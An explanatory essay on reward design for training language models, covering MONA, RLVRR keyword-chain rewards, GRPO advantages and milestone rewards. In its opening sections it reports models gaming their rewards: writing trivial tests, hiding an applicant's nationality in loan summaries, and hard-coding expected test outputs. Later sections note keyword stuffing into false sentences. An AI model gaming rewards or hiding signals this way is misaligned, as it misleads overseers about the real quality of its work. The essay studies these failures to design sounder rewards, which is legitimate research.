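Even accurate scores for each step can lead to reward hacking if an early step can make a later score easier to earn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a two-step programming task. The model first writes ten tests for a problem, and a second language model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem well. The first model then writes a program and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes.

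Suppose a model earns 0.09 in the first step for writing either simple or thorough tests, and its program then earns 1 on the simple tests but only 0.5 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with everything that follows, so simple tests get 1.09, thorough tests get 0.59, and training favours the simple ones. In the experiment, the model trained this way was rewarded at each step but still learned to hack the reward by writing tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back.

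MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each step only with

r_i = r_i^I + r_i^A,

where r_i^I is the immediate reward and r_i^A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be later. The actual later rewards are left out. In the example above, the first step earns 0.09 either way, so training has no reason to prefer simple tests. With exactly the same ratings and test results as ordinary training, the MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The result held across ten runs of each method, although the researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it would have room to improve.

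The approval must not depend on what happens next. In a second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used this hidden signal to decide. MONA prevented this. But the hidden signal returned when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, because a summary that leaked nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval.

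Training with MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during the game but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, when overseers could usually still detect and correct hacks.

MONA also does not prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues count a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. An essay that is scored once, when it is finished, is therefore a single step, whether the score is pass-or-fail or comes from a reward chain. In that case there is no later reward for MONA to withhold.

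## How is a reward chain built and scored?

In RLVRR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, a language model turns reference answers into lists of keywords and small checking programs before training. During training, ordinary code uses these keywords and programs to score each rollout, so no model has to judge the answers.

### Writing the chain before training

The prompts come from a set of 100,000 open-ended prompts and answers that Jiang and other researchers released with an earlier paper, *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025). That paper describes two ways to make such pairs from web pages. A model can attach a rewriting request to a page and carry out the request, or it can treat the page as an answer, infer a question that would lead to it, and draft and refine a new answer. For RLVRR, the researchers replaced all the answers with ones from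 GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and picked 10,000 examples at random for training.

GPT-4o-mini also built the chains, in four steps for each prompt:

1. It wrote two more answers, which made three references in all.
2. It listed the key points that a good answer needs, working from the question alone.
3. For each key point, it picked keywords from each reference. A keyword has at most two words and should express a core fact, concept or entity.
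4. It wrote three to six short Python functions that check an answer's style, and gave them weights that add up to 1.

The keywords make up about 15% of a reference on average, or roughly 100 tokens of a typical 650-token answer. Each key point has its own short chain of keywords, so a prompt with six key points has six chains, and the order of the key points does not affect the score.

The style functions return true or false. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to test measurable features, such as word count, number of paragraphs, headings and lists, to allow small deviations from the reference, and not to judge the facts. The language model only writes the functions, and Python runs them, though Jiang and colleagues call this "LLM-based verification" in their abstract. They also say the content score implicitly captures tone, which seems doubtful because a kind reply and a curt one can contain the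 same keywords.

To remove faulty chains, the software finally scores each reference with its own chain and drops the example only if the content score and the style score are both below 0.7. This check is limited because a reference compared with itself matches perfectly on every key point whose keywords occur in it. Its content score falls only if GPT-4o-mini chose keywords that are not in the text, perhaps because it paraphrased. The check also doesn't detect factual errors in the reference.

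### Scoring a rollout

For each key point, a text search lists every occurrence of the keywords in the rollout, in order and including repeats, and does the same for the reference. The software then finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two lists, which is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, even if other items come in between. For the lists A B C D and B A C D, one LCS is A C D, with a length of three.

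A program can compute this length without trying every combination. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS for the first i items of one list and the first j items of the other, with L = 0 if either number is 0. Then

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if item i of the first list equals item j of the second,

and otherwise L(i, j) = max(L(i − 1, j), L(i, j − 1)).

Two lists of ten keywords need only 100 of these small steps.

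If K_z is the reference's list for a key point, K_y the rollout's list, and M the number of key points, the content score is

r_c = (1/M) Σ len(LCS(K_z, K_y)) / max(len(K_z), len(K_y)),

where the sum runs over the key points. Because the formula divides by the longer list, both missing keywords and surplus ones lower the score. Every key point counts equally, however many keywords it has. A keyword from a list of two is therefore worth three times as much as one from a list of six.

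When there are three references, the software computes the fraction for each one and keeps the highest, separately for each key point. A rollout can therefore get full marks by matching one reference on the first point and another on the second, without closely resembling either as a whole. The style checks are less flexible because GPT-4o-mini wrote only one set per prompt, from a single reference.

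The style score adds up the weights of the checks that the rollout passes:

r_s = Σ w_n c_n(y),

where w_n is the weight of check n, and c_n(y) is 1 if rollout y passes it and 0 otherwise. The final reward is the plain average, (r_c + r_s)/2.

### An invented example

One test question that Jiang and colleagues discuss is whether the Facebook corporation changed its name. The keywords and answers in this example are invented. Suppose one key point is the new name and its date, and the reference contains the sentence "Facebook became Meta Platforms in October 2021". The keywords are *Facebook*, *Meta Platforms* and *October 2021*. The last column of the table shows what a rollout would earn if the software only counted how many of these keywords appear.

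| Keywords in the rollout, in order | LCS | Longer list | Score | Simple count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Meta Platforms, October 2021 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same three, then the same three again | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Facebook, Meta Platforms, Facebook, October 2021 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| October 2021, Facebook, Meta Platforms | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Facebook | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

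A rollout that repeats the whole list gets half the full score, while a simple count would give it the full score. The penalty also affects ordinary writing. The rollout in the third row loses a quarter of its score for mentioning Facebook a second time, perhaps at the start of a new sentence. The fourth row could be the sentence "In October 2021, Facebook became Meta Platforms", which says the same as the reference but starts with the date. The scores don't depend on whether the rollout is true, so a denial with the same keywords in the same order would also score 1.

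The last row could come from the answer "Facebook has been called Meta since 2021", which is correct but does not contain the keywords *Meta Platforms* or *October 2021*. A second reference with the keywords *Facebook*, *Meta* and *2021* can fix this, because the same answer scores 3/3 against it and the software keeps the higher score.

Suppose the prompt has a second key point, the reason for the change, and the rollout from the first row contains one of that point's two keywords. Its content score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The style checks test for a similar length (weight 0.5), a single paragraph (0.3) and no headings (0.2). The rollout has the right length and no headings, but it has two paragraphs, so its style score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Its reward is (0.75 + 0.7)/2 = 0.725.

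### What is left after averaging

GRPO receives only the 0.725, which doesn't show that the rollout was missing a keyword about the reason or had one paragraph too many. A reward of 0.5 could come from a rollout that has every keyword but fails every style check, or from one that has no keywords but passes every style check.

Averaging the links removes information. In a simpler chain of five links, each either present or absent, there are 2^5 = 32 possible patterns, so a separate result for each link could carry up to 5 bits. The average has only six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so it carries at most log2 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, which would require all six values to be equally common. If each link is present half the time, independently of the others, the average carries 2.2 bits, because 20 of the 32 patterns score either 0.4 or 0.6.

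GRPO uses the total only as a measure of how good the rollout is, so it would not recover the pattern even if unequal weights, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, gave every pattern a different total. These weights would also rank a rollout with only the last link, for a total of 16, above a rollout with the other four, for a total of 15. The scores in RLVRR can take many more than six values because the keyword lists differ in length and the style checks differ in weight, but GRPO cannot recover the pattern from them either.

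GRPO can lose more information when it compares rollouts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail items. If one rollout passes neither item, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that adding scores before normalizing gives many different combinations the same advantage. RLVRR combines its content and style scores this way.

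*GDPO* addresses this by normalizing each item separately across the group and then adding the results. In the example with two rollouts, this gives having both items twice the advantage of having one. But separate normalization does not always help. If two of three rollouts have only the first item and the third has only the second, the normalized scores for the two items are exact opposites, and with equal weights they still cancel. Liu and colleagues say incorrectly that these rollouts would get nonzero advantages.

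Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, describe the same kind of loss for rubrics, and their algebra also fits a chain of present-or-absent links. They use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. A rollout's advantage is then a sum with one contribution from each item:

A_i = Σ w_j (z_ij − z̄_j),

where z_ij is 1 if rollout i has item j and 0 otherwise, z̄_j is the share of the group that has the item, and w_j is the item's share of the total weight. Suppose there are two items of equal weight, and half of the group has each. A rollout with the first item but not the second gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25 for one and −0.25 for the other. Its advantage is 0, so its reward does not push the model in either direction, even though the rollout did better than average on one item and worse on the other.

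### Does the chain guide individual tokens?

Jiang and colleagues compare RLVRR's "token-level guidance" to that of supervised fine-tuning, although every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* puts supervised fine-tuning and GRPO into one formula, which can be used to examine this comparison. In both methods, the update takes the direction that would make each token of a text more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. In fine-tuning, the text is a reference answer and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO the text is a rollout and the coefficient is its advantage, apart from the penalty for drift.

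Neither method weights a keyword more heavily than the words around it. But in fine-tuning, every token comes from a good answer and is an example of what to write at that point, while a rollout contains both good and bad tokens.

The phrase is true only statistically. Over many rollouts, training can pick out the keywords because answers that contain them tend to score higher. Training with a pass-or-fail reward can do this too, but a chain should do it faster because one more keyword usually changes the score even when the rest of the answer is poor.

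Fine-tuning also trains the model on words it would not have written, whereas RLVRR can reinforce a keyword only after the model has written it. Jiang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt and went through the prompts once. If the model includes a particular date in 1% of its answers, the chance that at least one of the eight contains it is 7.7%. The chain is therefore better suited to making the model state facts it can already produce more often than to adding new ones.

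*CoCA* shows what credit for individual tokens involves. Zhu and colleagues keep the contribution of each rubric item separate. They run the model over the finished rollout twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the criterion added, and measure how much its prediction changes at each token. Where the prediction changes a lot, they assume that the token matters for that criterion. If d_t is the size of the change at token t and T is the number of tokens, the token's weight is

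ω_t = T · e^(β d_t) / Σ_s e^(β d_s),

where the sum runs over all tokens and β controls how concentrated the credit is. The weights average 1, so they move credit between tokens without changing the item's average contribution or its sign.

Suppose that in the rollout with contributions of +0.25 and −0.25, the first half deals with the first item and the second half with the second. Each item has a weight of 1.5 in the half that deals with it and 0.5 in the other half. Tokens in the first half then get 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.25, and tokens in the second half get −0.25. The update now reinforces the first half and discourages the second, whereas the averaged reward had no effect on either.

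On seven medical and science benchmarks, this method did 4.2% better on average than ordinary rubric training. A keyword chain could do something similar with less work because the text search already finds each keyword's position, although RLVRR does not use these positions. However, rewarding only the keyword's own tokens might teach the model to insert keywords without writing sensible sentences around them.

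More detailed guidance can also make training worse. Zhu and colleagues tested a method in which the model learns to imitate, at every token, the predictions it makes when it can see the rubric. The average benchmark score fell from 55.3 before training to 50.4. Ordinary rubric training raised it to 60.3, and combining the two methods raised it to only 56.7. Zhu and colleagues explain that imitation follows the differences between the model's predictions with and without the rubric, which may not reflect whether the rollout meets the criteria.

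### What the chain costs

Jiang and colleagues estimate that preparing 10,000 prompts with GPT-4o-mini costs $21.36, or about a fifth of a cent per prompt. The two additional references account for $8.33, the keywords for $7.06, the style checks for $4.26 and the key points for $1.71. The estimate leaves out the first reference, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote and which would add about $4 at the same rate.

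They also timed training steps for a model with 3 billion weights on eight graphics processors. Random rewards, which take almost no computing, served as the baseline.

| Reward | Seconds per step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 121.56 | none |
| BLEU | 122.38 | 0.67% |
| Reward chain | 122.42 | 0.71% |
| Judge model with a rubric | 128.92 | 6.05% |
| The model's own probabilities | 129.38 | 6.43% |
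| Learned reward model | 131.62 | 8.28% |

The chain adds less than a second to each training step, while the reward model adds about ten seconds. Most of each step is spent writing the rollouts and updating the model, so replacing the reward model with a chain shortens training by only about 7%. It also frees memory, because the reward model in this comparison had 8 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model being trained. A designer does the remaining work for the chain before training, once per prompt, however many rollouts or training runs follow.

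## What did the reward-chain experiments find?

In tests on three small language models, RLVRR did better on open-ended tasks than every other method Jiang and colleagues tried. It beat a learned reward model by 1.9 to 2.7 points. The next-best method, supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many answers, scored 0.6 to 1.5 points below RLVRR.

### How the comparison worked

The three models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The main Qwen runs started from the base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The Llama runs started from the finished assistant, because GRPO works poorly on a weak base model. Each reinforcement learning run used GRPO with 10,000 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, and only the reward changed. Fine-tuning made three passes over either GPT-4o-mini's reference answers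 to the same 10,000 prompts or a set of 100,000.

Five benchmarks measured open-ended quality. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. In MT-Bench, the judge rates answers from 1 to 10. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions about wording and format, and FollowBench combines such checks with the judge's assessments. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge throughout. The table gives the average of the five scores over three runs.

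| Training | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 answers | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| The model's own probabilities | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Judge model with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 answers | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
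| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

The average mixes MT-Bench's ten-point ratings with percentages, so MT-Bench hardly counts. A whole extra point there raises the average by only 0.2.

The jump from 9.6 to 31.1 overstates how much the model learned from the chain, since a base model scores badly partly because it doesn't behave like an assistant. In runs that started from Qwen models already trained as assistants, RLVRR raised the 3B model from 29.3 to 36.4 and the 7B model from 41.0 to 46.4. Training with the reward model instead raised them to 33.7 and 44.5.

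### A small lead over more imitation

At 3B parameters, RLVRR led fine-tuning on ten times the data by only 0.6 points overall, although Jiang and colleagues write in their abstract that it "substantially outperforms" this baseline. The lead comes from Arena-Hard and IFEval. Fine-tuning did better on AlpacaEval, by 1.4 points, and the two methods were almost level on FollowBench and MT-Bench. For Llama, RLVRR led the same baseline by only 1.5 points, although Jiang and colleagues write that it beats all baselines by more than 2.

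The reported results include no measure of the variation between runs. If each benchmark question counts as a pass or fail, the choice of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about three quarters of a point. Some of that error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but a lead of 0.6 points is too small to rely on by itself. However, RLVRR scored higher on all three models, so it probably has a small but real advantage.

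"Ten times the data" also refers only to prompts and reference answers. During RLVRR, the model wrote 80,000 rollouts, which takes far more computing per prompt than fine-tuning.

RLVRR's reward chain compares more favourably with fine-tuning when both use about the same amount of reference text. Even with only one reference per prompt, RLVRR scored 30.7 at 3B, four points more than fine-tuning on 10,000 answers.

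RLVRR also did less damage to other skills than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning the 3B model on 100,000 answers lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4, while RLVRR raised it to 67.9. Over four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the model averaged 70.0 after RLVRR and 66.6 after this fine-tuning, a much bigger gap than on open-ended tasks. However, the chain does not account for every gain. RLVRR raised the 3B model's score on competition mathematics problems from 54.0 to 60.6, but training with random rewards raised it to 59.7.

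### How much depends on the references?

Jiang and colleagues repeated the 3B experiment using Llama3-70B-Instruct, a weaker model than GPT-4o-mini, to write both the references and the chains. RLVRR then scored 28.9, compared with 28.3 for fine-tuning on 100,000 of the new answers. Its lead over fine-tuning was again 0.6, but its lead over the reward model, which needs no references and had scored 28.8, shrank to 0.1. RLVRR's advantage over the reward model at this size seems to depend on having references as good as GPT-4o-mini's.

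The judge might also favour answers that resemble GPT-4o-mini's, since both models come from OpenAI. This cannot explain the whole advantage, because RLVRR also beat the reward model on IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, by 4.9 points with the 3B model and 4.6 with the 7B model.

### Which parts of the reward mattered?

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed or replaced one at a time and retrained the 3B base model.

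| Version of the reward | Open-ended average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords chosen without first listing key points | 30.2 |
| Style checks all weighted equally | 29.9 |
| No style checks | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen by word statistics | 27.4 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| Style checks only | 18.1 |

The content score matters most, since the average drops by 13 points without it. Replacing the LCS with a simple keyword count lowers it just as much. The two extra references add only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

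In the random-keyword version, the software picked 15% of the words in each reference at random, after removing common words such as "the". The model still scored 27.0, recovering 8.9 of the 13 points that the content score adds. About two thirds of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding any resemblance to the reference, and one third from having a language model choose the important words. Choosing words that are frequent in the reference but rare elsewhere did hardly better than choosing at random, and doubling their share to 30% lowered the score slightly, to 27.2.

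Without style checks, RLVRR used the keyword chain alone and scored 28.3, slightly below the reward model and level with the rubric judge, the two strongest rival rewards. The largest drop was on Arena-Hard, from 35.3 to 28.5, while IFEval fell by only 1.1 points. A judge may simply give higher scores to well-formatted answers of the expected length. Yin and colleagues checked their own results with a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting, but Jiang and colleagues do not report it.

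The style checks also make the comparison with BLEU uneven, because the BLEU reward had none. Without them, the chain's lead over BLEU shrinks from 7.3 points to 4.5.

The choice of prompts may also have put BLEU at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU works best on prompts where the model's first answers score low, but these experiments used a random sample of prompts. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with the same 3B model, BLEU averaged 33.8 and the reward model 36.2, a gap of 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 here. BLEU also beat fine-tuning in their experiments, though it did worse than fine-tuning here. The benchmarks, references and reward models differed too, so the choice of prompts may not fully explain the different results.

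### Mixing in mathematics

A company usually wants one model that can do mathematics and write good advice, so Jiang and colleagues trained the 3B base model on a mixture of 5,000 mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail reward and 5,000 open-ended prompts with reward chains. They compared it with several unmixed runs on six mathematics benchmarks and the same five open-ended benchmarks.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | Open-ended |
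|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics, pass-or-fail | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics, chain | 51.1 | 25.3 |
| 10,000 open-ended, chain | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half mathematics (pass-or-fail), half open-ended (chain) | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Half mathematics (pass-or-fail), half open-ended (reward model) | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The mixed run matched the best mathematics score and lost only 0.4 points on open-ended tasks. Halving the number of mathematics problems did not lower the mathematics score, perhaps because a few are enough. Yin and colleagues found that a newer Qwen model made most of its gains in mathematics and programming within the first 1,000 prompts.

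Jiang and colleagues conclude that chains fit better with mathematics training than a reward model does, since the mixture with the reward model scored 1.5 points lower on mathematics. Yin and colleagues found no such drop when they used the same reward model and also mixed mathematics problems with chat prompts in equal halves. Their mixed model solved 81.0% of a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 79.8% for a model trained on mathematics alone. They used a different training algorithm and repeated each prompt 15 times, so the reward model's poor result in Jiang and colleagues' experiment may be due to the set-up.

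### Diversity and memorisation

Rewarding resemblance to a reference could make a model's answers more alike. To test this, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each benchmark prompt and computed Self-BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the answers share, so a lower score means more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and the finished Qwen assistant 23.7, so the chain did not noticeably reduce variety in wording. Self-BLEU does not detect when answers make the same points in different words, which is the kind of sameness a keyword chain seems most likely to cause.

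The researchers also used a network that scores how similar two texts are in meaning to compare the models' answers with the references. On prompts from training, fine-tuning scored 0.85 and RLVRR 0.84. On new prompts, fine-tuning fell to 0.76 and RLVRR to 0.78. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning memorises while RLVRR learns what matters. The difference is small. Fine-tuning also made three passes through its examples and RLVRR only one, which could account for some of the memorisation.

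In another experiment, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 3B base model on 10,000 answers written by the RLVRR-trained model. It scored 29.2, compared with 26.7 after fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model that the RLVRR-trained model had learned from. The RLVRR-trained model's answers were probably easier to learn from because they were closer to what the base model would write anyway. Closeness alone was not enough, because training on answers from a fine-tuned copy of the base model gave only 25.0.

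### The missing pass-or-fail baseline

None of the rival methods gives a whole open-ended answer a pass or a fail, although the case for reward chains starts from the weakness of that kind of reward. BLEU, the reward model and the model's own probabilities all give scores with many levels. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether their rubric judge used the weighted sum or the overall rating of Gunjal and colleagues, but both have more than two levels. The experiments therefore compare one graded reward with others, and cannot show that pass-or-fail rewards are inefficient or encourage reward hacking in open-ended tasks. A direct test would have a judge pass or fail each whole answer to the same 10,000 prompts.

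The closest thing to such a test is in the mathematics table, where a pass-or-fail reward and a chain were each applied to 10,000 mathematics problems. The pass-or-fail reward did 0.8 points better on mathematics, and the chain did 2.7 points better on open-ended tasks. This fits the idea that models learn something about writing from a chain that they don't learn from a check of the final answer. The mathematics result also suggests that replacing a reliable check with a chain may do slight harm.

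Yin and colleagues made a similar comparison on questions from many subjects, all with known answers. Switching from a verifier of the final answer to a reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1 to 47.8 and changed no mathematics score by more than 1.5 points. With the reward model and ordinary chat prompts, the AlpacaEval score reached 61.2. These results support the complaint that checking final answers does little to improve open-ended quality. But they come from a learned reward model, so they are not evidence for reward chains in particular.

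### Answer length as evidence against hacking

Jiang and colleagues base their claim that RLVRR is robust against hacking mainly on a graph of answer length during training. Answers kept getting longer with the reward model, while with RLVRR they grew at first, then shortened and levelled off. The researchers conclude that RLVRR does not exploit length to gain reward.

This result is unsurprising because the style score's checks can test length, so an answer that grows too long can lose reward directly. The reward model had no such check. The graph shows that a penalty for the wrong length controls length, but one could add the same penalty to a reward model. The graph provides no evidence about other hacks, such as putting the right keywords into false or empty sentences.

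In the same graph, RLVRR's reward rises more steadily than those of its rivals, but this is not evidence against hacking, because reward also rises when a model learns to exploit a flaw in it. Quality must also rise by some independent standard. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this for rubrics by training against one judge and evaluating with three leading models from different families. The benchmarks used for RLVRR are partly independent of its reward, and scores on them did improve. However, they measure only the trained model, not how it changed during training, and one pass through 10,000 prompts leaves little time for a hack to spread. The RLVRR study also had no human evaluation. Chang and colleagues did have people compare answers from their BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained models, and found them equally good.

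### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or independently tested RLVRR on other models. Researchers have continued to work on reference-based rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail check with a graded score for how consistent an answer is with the reference. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds the reference to the GRPO group. If the reference scores well, it raises the group's average, so trivial rollouts that would otherwise look acceptable get a negative advantage.

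*SD-GRPO* (2026) comes closest to a chain with a separate reward for each link. It trains models to write long answers about images, such as captions for a series of pictures. It divides each answer into consecutive segments and scores each one against the matching segment of the reference, so the answer receives a list of rewards instead of a single average. This method requires answers that divide naturally into the same parts as the reference, and advice and essays often don't.

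As of late 2026, the models in the RLVRR experiments are small and about two years old, which is still common in research. *Many Voices, One Reward*, a July 2026 study of rubrics, also trained the 3B version of Qwen2.5. A more serious limitation is that all three RLVRR models were weaker than the model that wrote their references, as the gains from plain fine-tuning suggest. RLVRR rewards a model for resembling those references, and nobody appears to have tested whether it still helps a model whose writing is already as good as the references.

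## What does the order of a chain add?

Some answers are correct only if their parts come in the right order. A doctor should diagnose an illness before prescribing for it, and an argument needs its premises before its conclusion. A reward that checks order can distinguish a sound answer from one that has the same parts in the wrong order. It should also be harder for a model to get by scattering the right words through its answer.

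RLVRR checks order only among the keywords for a single key point, such as a company's old name, its new name and the date of the change. If the diagnosis and the treatment are separate key points, a rollout that gives the treatment before the diagnosis loses no reward for it.

A rollout can also get much of the score with its keywords out of order. If it contains every keyword for a point once, in random order, its average score under the longest common subsequence (LCS) is 0.67 for three keywords and 0.56 for five.

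### Replacing the LCS with a count

The main evidence for the LCS is an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues replaced it with "direct matching", the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the rollout. They retrained the 3B base model and compared the result with full RLVRR and with a version that had only the style checks.

| Benchmark | Full RLVRR | Direct matching | Style checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
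| AlpacaEval 2 | 23.7 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 35.3 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| IFEval | 37.7 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| FollowBench | 51.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Average | 31.1 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

Direct matching did about as well as having no content reward. Even randomly chosen keywords did much better when scored with the LCS, at 27.0, so the scoring rule mattered more than the choice of keywords. Jiang and colleagues say direct matching failed because it ignores order and because it led the model to write very long answers to include more keywords.

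The long answers could explain the collapse even if order has no effect. Under direct matching, another sentence can add a keyword but can never lower the content score. The style checks can test length, but each check is pass-or-fail. Suppose failing the length check lowers the style score by 0.3, and therefore the total reward by 0.15. A longer answer that raises the share of keywords from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.2 to the total reward, which more than offsets that loss. Once an answer has failed the check, the check doesn't penalize any further length.

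LCS scoring differs from direct matching in two ways. It takes account of order, and it divides by the longer of the two keyword lists, which penalises repetition. One can keep the second feature and drop the first. For each keyword k, let n_z(k) be the number of times it occurs in the reference's list K_z, and n_y(k) the number of times it occurs in the rollout's list K_y. An order-free score is then

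overlap = Σ min(n_z(k), n_y(k)) / max(len(K_z), len(K_y)),

where the sum runs over the keywords. The LCS can never be longer than the sum in the numerator, and any difference between the two scores is due to order alone. The table compares the scores for the invented example about Facebook's change of name.

| Keywords in the rollout | LCS | Order-free overlap | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|
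| All three in order, then again | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All three in reverse order, three times over | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| The date first, then the other two in order | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three in reverse order, once | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, the penalty for repetition comes entirely from the divisor. The second row also shows that checking order does not by itself penalize repetition. The rollout lists the keywords backwards every time, but taking one keyword from each pass still gives the reference's order. If the LCS score were divided by the length of the reference's list, this rollout would get full marks.

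The missing experiment is training the same model with the order-free overlap and changing nothing else. If the average stayed near 31, order would add little, and if it fell to about 18, order would be essential. Based on the reported timings, one run would probably take less than a day on eight GPUs. The result would probably be closer to 31, because long answers tend to repeat their main terms and the divisor penalises that repetition with or without order.

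In the third row, a true sentence loses a third of its score because it starts with the date. Using three references helps if at least one of them also starts with the date. If half of all good answers did, and the references were independent, at least one would match the rollout's order 87.5% of the time. References from a single model are probably more alike than independent ones. In the experiments, the two extra references added only 0.4 points, so either mismatches in order do little harm or the extra references rarely fix them.

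### Reward machines

Order is easier to check when the links are events in an environment, such as a robot reaching a room. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a way to write such rewards that they first proposed in 2018. A reward machine is a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. In its simple form, it has two functions,

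δ_u: U × 2^P → U ∪ F and δ_r: U × 2^P → ℝ,

where U is the set of ordinary states, F the set of end states, and P the set of events that the software can detect. Given the current state and the events that have just occurred, δ_u gives the next state and δ_r the reward.

Their running example is a robot in an office building. Suppose it must fetch coffee, then collect the mail, then go to the office. The machine starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 when the robot reaches the coffee. Reaching the mail then moves it to state 2, and reaching the office after that ends the task with a reward of 1. If the robot passes the mail before it has the coffee, the machine stays in state 0, and the robot has to return to the mail after getting the coffee. Reaching the coffee a second time does not change the machine's state.

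A reward machine can enforce an order while giving a reward only at the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has a mining example in which three events must happen in sequence. The reward is 0 for each of the first six steps and 1 for the seventh. A designer could also attach a reward to each of the three events.

Knowing the machine's state at every step can speed up learning. If the robot reaches the office without the coffee, this counts in ordinary learning only as a failed attempt to find coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues' software also calculates what the same move would have earned in every other state, so the robot learns the way to the office before it needs to go there. RLVRR cannot use order in this way because GRPO receives one number for the whole answer.

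Rewards for intermediate steps can help or hurt, depending on what they reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step reset the agent's position, so it had to remember the path. With a reward only for success, one type of network succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a reward for each step forward along the path raised the success rate to 75%, while adding a tiny reward for returning to squares the agent already knew lowered it to 7%. The three reward schemes ranked in the same order for all five types of network with a memory. Both extra rewards came about equally often, so frequent feedback alone was not enough to improve performance.

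### Milestones for language-model agents

In 2026, several groups used similar rewards to train language models that operate phones and websites. The links in these reward chains are milestones, intermediate events such as opening the right page.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) enforces order most strictly. A language model reads a successful attempt at a phone task and writes an ordered list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". During training, a pointer marks the next milestone. After each action, a small network compares a description of the action with that milestone only, so reaching a later milestone early earns nothing. If the description and the milestone are close enough in meaning, the agent earns a reward and the pointer moves to the next milestone.

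In failed attempts, every step also earns k/K, where k is the number of the K milestones that the agent reached. In successful attempts, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward, so unnecessary steps earn nothing extra. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Success or failure only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
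| A model's score for each step | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Ordered milestones | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The milestones helped, but the main experiments do not test the effect of their order separately. They vary where the milestones come from, whether failed attempts earn k/K, and whether the milestone reward fades during training, but they all use the pointer.

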